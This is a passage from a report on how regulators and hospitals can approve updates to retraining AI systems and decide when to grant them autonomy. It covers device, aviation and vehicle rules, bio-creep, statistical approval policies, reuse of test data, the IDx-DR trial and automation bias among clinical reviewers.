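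Britain helped write the principles but has been slower to turn them into law. Its medical device regulations date from 2002 and implemented older EU directives that were not written with self-retraining software in mind. In 2022, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a project on adaptive AI called Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship. New rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and that September the government created a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care.

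Stricter monitoring helps catch bad updates, but it does not give makers advance permission to change their devices. Britain also accepts many devices approved under EU rules, so some British hospitals will receive updates that a European notified body assessed under the EU's unsettled test.

### Aviation's preference for frozen models

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes learned AI, which is locked before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. Engineers can examine a learned model as a fixed design and repeat the examination for each new version. A learning model's safety case would have to stay valid while the model changed, and the roadmap offers no finished method for showing that.

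The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drew the same line in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes learning during operation. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The Omnibus requires EU aviation rules to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account, but does not make the Act's exemption for planned changes apply to aircraft.

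A developer can still replace a frozen model with a new version. Aviation rules classify a change to an approved design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, including the aircraft's reliability and operating characteristics. Every other change is major and needs closer review. The authorities can delegate some of this work. In Europe, for instance, an approved design organization may classify changes and approve minor ones itself. The authority has checked the organization's competence and procedures, but it has not authorized a future model based on a list of intended changes.

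This arrangement is cautious, but a model that performs badly in a new kind of weather cannot learn from its first hundred encounters with it. Its developers have to collect the data, retrain the model and take the new version through the change process. Airlines already update equipment this way, so the burden is more familiar to them than it would be to a hospital software company that hopes to issue an update every month.

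### Approval of a car maker's update process

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, applies to road vehicle software in general, not AI specifically. A manufacturer must first show the approval authority that it has a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The authority also approves each vehicle type for its ability to receive updates safely.

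For every update, the manufacturer has to identify the vehicles concerned, check that the new software is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or any function that an authority has approved, such as braking or steering. It must keep records of that assessment and inform the vehicle's user. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or go into a safe state.

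Even with the process certificate, a manufacturer may still need an extension or a new approval for an update that affects the basis of an existing approval. In effect, the authority trusts the manufacturer to identify these updates and focuses on them. Software identification numbers, linked to the regulation for each function, let an inspector check whether a car's software matches its approval.

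This works best when engineers can tell which functions a change will affect. Retraining makes that harder because the new weights can alter a model's behavior in situations where no change was intended. A manufacturer may follow its procedures and still underestimate an update's effects, and the regulation includes no standard accuracy test for retrained models that could catch the mistake.

### One retraining change under three sets of rules

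The retrained alarm is the example here too. Aviation rules do not cover hospital equipment, so the aviation example is a cockpit system that warns of obstacles on the runway and has the same results before and after retraining. The European column shows how the AI Act would treat the alarm once the high-risk rules apply to devices.

| How the retraining happens | US device rules | EU AI Act | Aviation rules |
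|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model as planned at the first review | Release without a new application | Probably no new assessment, though device law may still require approval | Treat the new version as a design change and classify it |
| Engineers retrain it without a plan | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if the change affects compliance | Treat the new version as a design change and classify it |
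| The software retrains itself in use, within planned limits | Possible if the plan authorizes automatic updates | Expressly exempt from a new assessment | No established route to approval |

In the US and the EU, but not in aviation, a plan made at the first review affects whether an update counts as a new system. For the runway system, a one-point loss in detection would probably make the change major, since it affects how reliably the system warns the crew. The drop in false alarms might well justify approval, but somebody would have to look at both figures before the new version flew.

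For the alarm, the FDA reviews the margin as part of the plan and leaves the testing to the maker. The EU allows at least as much in principle, and its exemption for software that retrains itself is more explicit than anything in the FDA's examples. But the EU leaves the maker and the notified body to agree on the margin, so a European plan could be stricter or looser than an American one for the same alarm.

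## Can a series of acceptable updates add up to a worse system?

Suppose the maker of the intensive care alarm retrains it once a year, and each retraining lowers the share of unstable patients it detects by two percentage points. Each version also sounds slightly fewer false alarms. The maker compares each version only with its predecessor, using the five-point non-inferiority margin, so every update passes. After five years the alarm detects 80% of unstable patients, down from 90%, so it misses 200 of every 1,000, twice as many as at the start.

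Statisticians call this effect bio-creep. The term comes from trials in which a company shows that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the comparator for the next, effectiveness can drop slightly each time. The risk is greater with software because a maker can produce new versions much faster than new drugs. Larger tests do not help, because they make it more certain that a version that performs two points worse will pass a test that allows a five-point loss.

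Comparing each version with a fixed baseline limits the damage. If the maker tests every version against the original, the third update, at 84%, is six points down and should fail. But a fixed baseline does not protect later improvements. If early updates raise the alarm's sensitivity to 95%, a version that detects only 87% can still pass against the original, even though it is eight points worse than the alarm nurses are using. The FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the most recent one would prevent that sudden drop, but not a decline from 95% to 87% in four steps of two points.

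### Six policies for approving updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model and a policy that automatically accepts or rejects them. A version counts as acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than five points below the comparator's and at least one of them is higher.

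Four of the six policies are simple: approve everything, never update, test each version against the latest approved one, or test it against the original. The other two compare a new version with every version approved so far and limit errors across the whole series of tests. The overall limit matters because a policy that rarely makes a mistake in one test will eventually make one if the maker keeps submitting updates.

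One of the stricter policies limits the bad approval count. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. Each test uses up part of this error allowance, which the maker gets back once the test drops out of the window. Without the window, the allowance would run down until hardly any update could pass.

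The other strict policy limits the ratio of bad approvals to one plus the number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, so a maker that demonstrates real progress is allowed more bad approvals. Feng, Emerson and Simon counted benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could inflate its number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

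| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly worsen | Final sensitivity when proposals rise and fall | Average sensitivity over time when training data grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
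| Limit bad approval ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposal lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. When the policy compared each proposal only with the latest version, about nine updates passed and the model ended up roughly seven points worse on both measures. Each update was a plausible trade, like the alarm's exchange of a few missed emergencies for fewer false alarms.

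Comparing proposals with the original version worked well in the first simulation but badly in the second, where proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately worsened and improved. This policy put about 43 versions into use and lost much of the early gain. Comparing proposals with the latest version did slightly better there than the strict policies. But only the strict policies did well in both simulations, and a maker can't know in advance which pattern its updates will follow.

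The third simulation shows the drawback of the strict policies. The maker retrained the same model on a growing set of data, so most proposals were improvements. The strict policies put about three versions into use, compared with 39 when every version was approved. The model reached about 95% sensitivity under every policy that allowed updates, but took longer to do so under the strict ones. Their average sensitivity over the run was 1.5 points lower than with comparison to the latest version and almost ten points lower than with no testing, so most of the delay came from requiring any proof at all.

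In a fourth simulation, designed to disadvantage the strict policies, every proposed update was a large improvement. Average sensitivity was 75.3% under the bad-approval-count policy, 77.1% under comparison with the latest version and 79.0% with no testing. The paper's text reports a 4% gap in final performance between the ratio policy and comparison with the latest version, but its results table shows both finishing at about 80%.

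### When the patients change as well

All these guarantees depend on a reasonably stable population. Feng, Emerson and Simon let performance rise and fall over time in their last simulation, with every proposal worse on average than the version in use. The bad approval count remained under control as long as the proposals were always worse. When the proposals looked better at certain moments, the policy approved some of them, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. They suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

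*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) tries to relax the assumption of stability. Feng's method uses recent results to adjust how readily it approves updates. It can also abstain, which for the alarm would mean leaving a patient to ordinary observation by nurses. If each abstention counts as a fixed loss, the average loss from the deployed system cannot exceed that amount plus a chosen margin, as long as the population shifts only a limited amount from one period to the next. The method also needs a correct diagnosis for every patient in the monitoring sample, which hospitals often can't supply quickly.

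A changing population also makes it hard to tell whether an update has helped. Imagine that a model scores 0.6 on last year's patients and its successor scores 0.8 on this year's. The new model may be better, or this year's patients may be easier to diagnose. A group of FDA scientists, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate the two explanations by running the old model on the new patients:

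- Learning is the new model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on the same data.
- Potential is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data.
- Retention is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier data sets, with recent ones counting more.

The visible change in score equals learning minus potential. If the old and new models both score 0.8 on this year's patients, learning is zero and the whole improvement comes from an easier test.

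Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on X-ray models as the mix of patients and imaging methods shifted over several updates. In the experiment with the fastest shift, the model's best score coincided with the lowest potential, a sign that easier data explained much of the score. When they froze most of the model's layers, retention held steady but performance declined because the model could not adapt to the new population. They set no pass marks, but a minimum for retention would have caught the X-ray model that improved in Boston and got worse at the site where it was first trained.

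### Testing again on the same patients

New test data are expensive, so makers have a reason to reuse the data they have. Even if a maker learns only whether each version passed, it can use those results to fit later versions to the quirks of the test set.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated how much a model can deteriorate through approved changes. They started with the best possible model, so that every change made it worse, and had a simulated developer try 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The developer altered the weight on an irrelevant variable and, whenever a change passed, pushed further in the same direction. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%, but the developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests showed an AUC increase of at least 0.02, but the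 AUC had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

This developer was trying to exploit a small test set, so the 75% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. An honest developer who keeps the best of many versions will usually overfit less.

One remedy is to release only a pass or fail for each version and make each test stricter. The crudest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among all the tests the developer might have run. With 15 pass-or-fail results, there are 32,767 possible tests, because each result can lead to a different next version. The correction protects against overfitting but makes good updates very hard to approve. In a simulation with 800 test cases, where most updates were beneficial, an average of two out of 15 updates passed.

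Feng, Pennello and colleagues recovered some of the lost approvals by passing the unused error allowance from each approved update on to later tests, and by accounting for how similar successive versions usually are. Their best method approved 5.5 updates on average and ended with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under the crude correction. It required the developer to specify in advance an exact procedure for generating hypothetical updates. The closer the real updates stayed to that procedure, the easier they were to approve, which gives developers a statistical reason to plan their changes. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive care records, in a model that predicted dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

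Testing each update on fresh data prevents overfitting to the test data, but the alarm's maker would have to find another 1,000 unstable patients each time, and errors would still accumulate. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that analyze data and decide, for example, whether a generic drug delivers its active substance like the original. Each successive update gets a smaller share of a fixed error allowance. The share for update number *r* is proportional to 1/*r*², so the first update gets about 61%, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The shares never add up to more than the total allowance, however many updates the developer proposes.

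The method also tests each version on newly simulated data in which the correct answer is known to be no. The target rate of false positive decisions was 5%. Without the method, the rate reached 9.8% in the drug example and 18.3% in an example about launching product features. With it, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power of the best valid updates. The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Simulating a drug study is much easier than simulating an intensive care patient, so the method may not transfer to the alarm.

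Another way to reduce the cost is to have experts diagnose fewer patients. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), old and new models typically agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases, and the cases on which they agree do not affect the difference in their error rates. In the alarm's test, the two versions disagreed on 410 of 10,000 patients, so doctors could review only those 410 records. That would show which version makes fewer errors, but not which emergencies both versions miss. The maker would also need to know how many patients were unstable to calculate sensitivity.

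Makers of systems that produce text may be tempted to have a language model grade the output instead of doctors. If they also use the model's grades to choose an update, those grades are no longer independent evidence about that update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) therefore proposes a separate clinical evaluation of any change selected this way.

### Gains on average and losses for some patients

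An update can pass a valid test on fresh data and still harm a particular group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 unstable patients in the alarm's test have pacemakers. The original version detects 90 of them and 810 of the other 900. A retrained version detects 75 of the patients with pacemakers and 837 of the others. Overall sensitivity rises from 90% to 91.2%, while sensitivity for patients with pacemakers falls by 15 points.

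Small groups make it difficult to require non-inferiority in every important group, which is the obvious safeguard. Suppose a different update catches five of the 100 pacemaker patients that the original missed and misses five that the original caught, so sensitivity is unchanged. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about six, so the update fails a five-point margin. With the same rate of disagreement, the maker would need more than 300 such patients to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing.

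A wider margin for small groups would let more updates through but also allow larger losses among the patients for whom the evidence is already weakest. Collecting extra cases from those groups is usually better, even though it raises the cost of each update. Bio-creep can also occur within a single group while the overall figures improve, so the comparison with the original has to cover each group separately.

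### Updates that make users' knowledge out of date

People who work with a model learn when to trust it. A nurse may know from experience that the model's alarm is unreliable in patients with pacemakers and check those patients herself. If an update corrects that weakness but introduces errors in patients with kidney disease, she may keep checking the patients with pacemakers instead of those with kidney disease.

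Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with online workers in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Each worker played a game in which an AI labeled objects as defective or not. The worker could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or compute the correct answer for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its labels earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to discover the pattern in its errors, for example that it failed on blue squares.

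After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the remaining errors fit the familiar pattern (for example, the AI might now fail only on small blue squares), and their scores improved. For others, the updated AI made new kinds of errors. These workers scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate AI because they had to learn the updated one's weaknesses.

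The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but it is weak evidence about the effect's size in a hospital. The game gave immediate feedback and had simple error patterns, and the players had no expertise to fall back on. A nurse may take much longer to notice a new pattern because real emergencies are rare. But she may never have formed such a precise idea of the old alarm's errors, in which case the update would disrupt less.

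Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. The retrained alarm from the earlier test scores 98.7%, since it keeps 8,880 of the original's 9,000 correct results. The researchers also trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit default and death in the hospital. Those updates scored only 40% to 76%, although every new model had a better AUC than its predecessor. The small first training set probably exaggerates the problem, because few makers would release a model trained on 200 cases.

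Developers can raise the compatibility score by penalizing the new model during training for errors on cases the old model handled correctly. Modest gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly, but large gains reduce it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's history to get a better trade-off. Doing this for a medical device would multiply the number of versions to test.

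### Acceptance rules for a series of updates

A sound modification protocol would therefore need rules for the whole series as well as for each update. For the alarm, they might be:

- On the same recent patients, sensitivity is at most five points below the original's and at most two points below that of the best version approved so far.
- Sensitivity never falls below 85%, whatever the comparisons show. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) includes a floor of this kind because a new model can beat the old one after a change in the data has degraded both.
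- The plan fixes a total error allowance for all updates and the number of times the maker may use each test set. Developers learn only whether a version passed.
- Each high-risk group has its own margin and a minimum number of patients, and the maker compares results for that group with the original's.
- The maker reports which kinds of patients account for the new errors, and tells nurses before the update goes into use.
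- Every two years, outside experts review the accumulated changes and can restore an earlier version.

These rules would block some useful updates. The retrained alarm that cut false alarms by a fifth would fail the two-point limit because its results are compatible with a 2.4-point loss of sensitivity. To pass with the same detection rates, it would need a test on about 1,900 unstable patients, nearly twice as many as were tested.

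## What evidence justifies letting a system act with less supervision?

Before a hospital lets the intensive care alarm page the emergency team or adjust a patient's oxygen without waiting for a nurse, it needs to know how often the software is wrong and what happens to patients when nobody corrects it. Passing every test for updates shows only that a new version is about as good as the one it replaces.

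### From stored records to sampled review

The easiest evidence to gather comes from retrospective tests, which run the software on stored records with known outcomes. A hospital can test it on thousands of patients' records in an afternoon, including those of rare groups such as people with pacemakers, without putting anyone at risk. But according to *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, such tests can substantially overestimate how reliable the software will be in practice, where staff work under time pressure with interruptions and incomplete information.

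Shadow deployment uses live data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Researchers hid its predictions from clinicians for six months and compared them with the actual lengths of stay in 1,052 admissions. A British lung cancer project, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, also began in shadow mode, and the team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case.

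A shadow deployment can't show how people would respond to the system's output, because nobody acts on it. It might reveal that the alarm would have sounded 20 minutes before a nurse noticed the problem. The hospital still wouldn't know whether those 20 minutes would have helped the patient, or whether nurses would have started to ignore the alarm after a week of false ones. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, also notes that researchers conduct and report these trials in widely varying ways and lack formal guidance. A stage gate that requires "six months in shadow mode" therefore means little unless it also specifies how many emergencies the trial must include.

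When the software acts only after a nurse approves, the hospital can see how staff use its advice. But the results depend on both the software and the nurse. If 1,000 approved actions harm nobody, the nurse may have corrected 40 errors or none. A log of her corrections would help, although it would leave out the errors she accepted.

With later review, the software acts immediately and a clinician checks every case afterward. This is the first stage that shows how the software affects patients when nobody checks its decisions beforehand. It suits an action like paging the emergency team, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of the team's time. It is much less suitable for setting a drug dose, because a wrong dose may do permanent harm before the clinician reviews it. Reviewers may also judge a poor decision too leniently if they know that the patient recovered.

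Sampled review covers only some cases, and reducing review is often the reason for granting autonomy. Participants in PHTI's workshop considered it impractical for people to check every message from a mental health chatbot. A sample gives a good estimate of how often common errors occur but easily misses rare ones. Suppose the alarm software takes 10,000 actions a year and 10 of them are serious errors. A random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 10. The hospital can improve its chances of finding them by also reviewing every case with a warning sign, such as an unexpected transfer or death. It still needs the random sample to find errors that produce no warning sign.

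### How many clean cases are enough?

After a long run without failures, a system's failure rate may still be above zero. A formula called the rule of three gives the highest rate that remains plausible.

Suppose the software fails independently in each case with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

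| Cases without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures per 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Utah's threshold for automated prescription renewals is 250 cases, but after 250 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The hospital would need about 30,000 such cases to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000. Human drivers in the US travel roughly 100 million miles per death, so by the same formula, driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that they are as safe.

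A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. With one failure in 250 cases, a failure rate as high as 1.9% is plausible, and the hospital would need about 395 cases in total to bring the bound back down to 1.2%. The gate should specify in advance what happens after a failure. Otherwise, whoever runs the test can keep adding cases and stop when the figures look good.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the software will meet later. If 250 alarms come from 25 patients, they contain much less information than alarms from 250 patients. A count that combines several versions of the model may not describe any one of them. The count also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch half of all failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4% even after 250 cases with no recorded failures.

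### Why more serious harm requires more evidence

An error bound of 1.2% may be acceptable for one action and far too high for another. If the alarm software pages the emergency team 10,000 times a year, the bound allows 120 needless pages, which are a nuisance. If the software instead adjusts oxygen 10,000 times a year, and one wrong adjustment in ten injures a patient, the same bound allows 12 injuries. To limit the plausible number of injuries to one a year, the hospital would need to show an error rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, which would require 3,000 cases without an error.

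If staff can easily undo a mistake, the hospital can let the software act early and learn from later review. If they can't, later review comes after the harm is done, so the hospital needs evidence beforehand, from shadow deployment and from actions that a person approved first.

PHTI's participants also wanted more evidence where clinical risk is higher. In their example of blood pressure treatment, a retrospective review might be enough for a tool that assists a clinician, while a tool that starts treatment itself might need live monitoring and a minimum safety level. But they wanted to compare software with the care patients actually receive, which for some is no care. This is a good reason to tolerate a higher error rate where the alternative is worse, since patients also suffer while a hospital collects 30,000 cases. Someone still has to measure that rate, because otherwise nobody knows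 whether the software is better than the alternative.

The participants disagreed about whether to begin with low-risk or high-risk patients. Beginning with low-risk patients limits the damage from early mistakes, but error-free cases in that group provide little evidence about how the system would perform with sicker patients, so it may need separate approval for them.

### The trial behind IDx-DR

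In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images or the result. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that supported the decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites in 2017. The software's maker funded it, and the FDA advised on its design.

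Staff with no experience of photographing eyes received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. The software either prompted staff to take better pictures or reported whether it had detected more than mild disease. If it had, the patient should see an eye specialist. After three failed attempts, staff dilated the patient's pupils and tried again.

A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answer. An outside company locked the software before the trial and denied the maker access to it and to the results until the end, and nobody analyzed the data early. The maker therefore could not adjust the model or stop the trial when the results looked favorable.

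The goals, discussed with the FDA beforehand, were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. Among the 819 participants with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (95% confidence interval, 88.3% to 92.7%).

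Specificity exceeded its goal even at the lower end of its interval. Observed sensitivity exceeded 85%, but the lower end of its interval was below 85%, so IDx-DR would have failed a gate that required the lower end to reach that threshold.

Abràmoff and colleagues also checked whether missing data could have changed the result. Forty participants had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still enough to pass the formal test. There was less evidence on the most dangerous cases. The software flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but with so few patients, a miss rate of up to 17% remains plausible.

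The trial also shows how much a retrospective test can overstate a system's performance. An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop of about ten percentage points in the trial to a stricter reference standard, inexperienced photographers and a less selective group of patients.

The case for autonomy was still reasonable, given the alternative. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes had eye exams on schedule. The possible harm was also limited. A specialist sees every patient with a positive result before any treatment, and the next annual exam may catch a missed case. Data from the same 819 patients would be weak support for software that adjusts oxygen, because an error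 there can injure someone within minutes.

### Retinal screening since 2018

*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that IDx-DR screened 1,350 patients in one clinical practice between 2021 and 2023 and found no retinopathy in 795. Two retina specialists agreed with all 795 results. By the rule of three, they would disagree with fewer than about 0.4% of such results. But they looked at the same images as the software, so they could not find disease that the images didn't show. Another 209 patients had no usable result because their images were too poor.

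Image quality was a bigger problem at a German diabetes hospital where Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues studied 875 inpatients (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026). Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% of those with a complete expert grading in the US trial. Staff in Germany did not dilate pupils or retake pictures that the software had rejected. About half of the patients had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% in the US, and some already had advanced eye disease. The results therefore don't contradict the trial, but they show how much its success depended on the procedure around the software.

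Among German patients who received a result, the software overstated disease severity in 41.0% of cases and understated it in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overstatement as safe for the patient, but it can still send people to specialists unnecessarily.

Measured sensitivity also depends on how disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarizes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. A maker who could choose the standard after seeing the results could decide whether the system passed any sensitivity gate set between those two figures.

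Newer devices have higher reported accuracy. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, achieved 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity in its trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity in the main trial of AEYE-DS, which needs only one picture of each eye. The lower ends of both confidence intervals exceeded the trial's goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. In two smaller studies with a handheld camera, sensitivity was similar, but its confidence intervals began at 79% and 80%. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer of AEYE-DS.

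Much less evidence comes from routine use. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists published post-market evidence for IDx-DR but none for EyeArt or AEYE-DS. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that another AI system, at an Indian community health center, detected 78.9% of the disease that needed referral but only 26.5% of cases of macular edema, a swelling that threatens central vision.

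Most of these studies measured diagnostic accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. One randomized trial, ACCESS, came closer by measuring whether young people with diabetes completed their eye screening. Autonomous AI raised the completion rate to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. This is a real benefit because many patients skip their exams, but it isn't evidence of better vision.

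### Agreement with human reviewers

Few hospitals can run a trial like IDx-DR's for every increase in autonomy. An easier test to run is whether clinicians agree with the system. For example, a hospital might let the alarm software page the emergency team on its own once nurses have agreed with 95% of its decisions.

Agreement with clinicians is an imperfect test because clinicians make mistakes and disagree with one another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports Cohen's kappa scores of 0.50 to 0.78 among six ophthalmologists, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If a nurse is right in 90% of cases, perfect software will agree with her only 90% of the time and fail a gate that requires 95% agreement, while software that has learned to copy her mistakes could pass.

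Agreement is also weak evidence of good patient outcomes. A nurse and the alarm may both miss a slow decline, and the case will count as a success. PHTI's participants wanted performance targets based on clinical results, such as how long it takes to bring a patient's blood pressure under control. Outcome data take longer to collect, and outcomes depend on many things besides the system, so a hospital might use agreement as an early check and require outcome data before it removes human approval.

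The most serious problem is that reviewers who see the software's answer no longer judge independently, because automation bias makes them more likely to accept a wrong answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

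Training may not be enough to prevent this. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a randomized trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI. The 44 participants each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot. Half received correct suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

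*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given correct suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

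NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in one trial consulted the optional AI suggestions. But no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy well below it.

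Evidence from real patients is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that helped with referrals to specialists. Researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments, but could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that physicians would notice a rare error, and an agreement gate depends on that.

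Automation bias can let software pass a gate it would otherwise fail. Suppose the alarm software makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. Nurses who judge the cases without seeing its answers catch 80 of the errors, while nurses who see the answers first catch only 20, about the same proportion as the inexperienced radiologists. If neither group disputes a correct decision, measured agreement is 92% for the first group, which fails a 95% gate, and 98% for the second, which passes.

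### How to get independent reviews

The most direct remedy is blinded review, in which clinicians record their own decision before seeing the software's, so that its answer can't influence them. The readers in the IDx-DR trial worked this way, and a hospital can do the same during shadow deployment. Blinded review saves no time, because the clinician still does all the work. Once the software acts alone, a hospital could limit blinded review to a random sample of cases and ask a second clinician to settle disagreements. The second clinician should also review some of the cases in which the first clinician and the software agree, since both may be wrong.

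Another remedy is to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. The hospital can then use that rate to adjust its other figures, so finding eight real errors would suggest there were about ten. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the measured detection rate will be too high, and someone must remove them before they reach a patient. The trials by Dratsch and Qazi show that planted errors can measure automation bias, but not that using them routinely would make reviewers more careful.

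The makers could also change how the software presents its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had 72 physicians diagnose six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a red, yellow or green rating for each case, based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The effect is encouraging but uncertain, and it would probably disappear when all the models make the same mistake. The ratings also make the reviewer depend on more models, which may improve care but doesn't provide the independent judgment that a gate needs.

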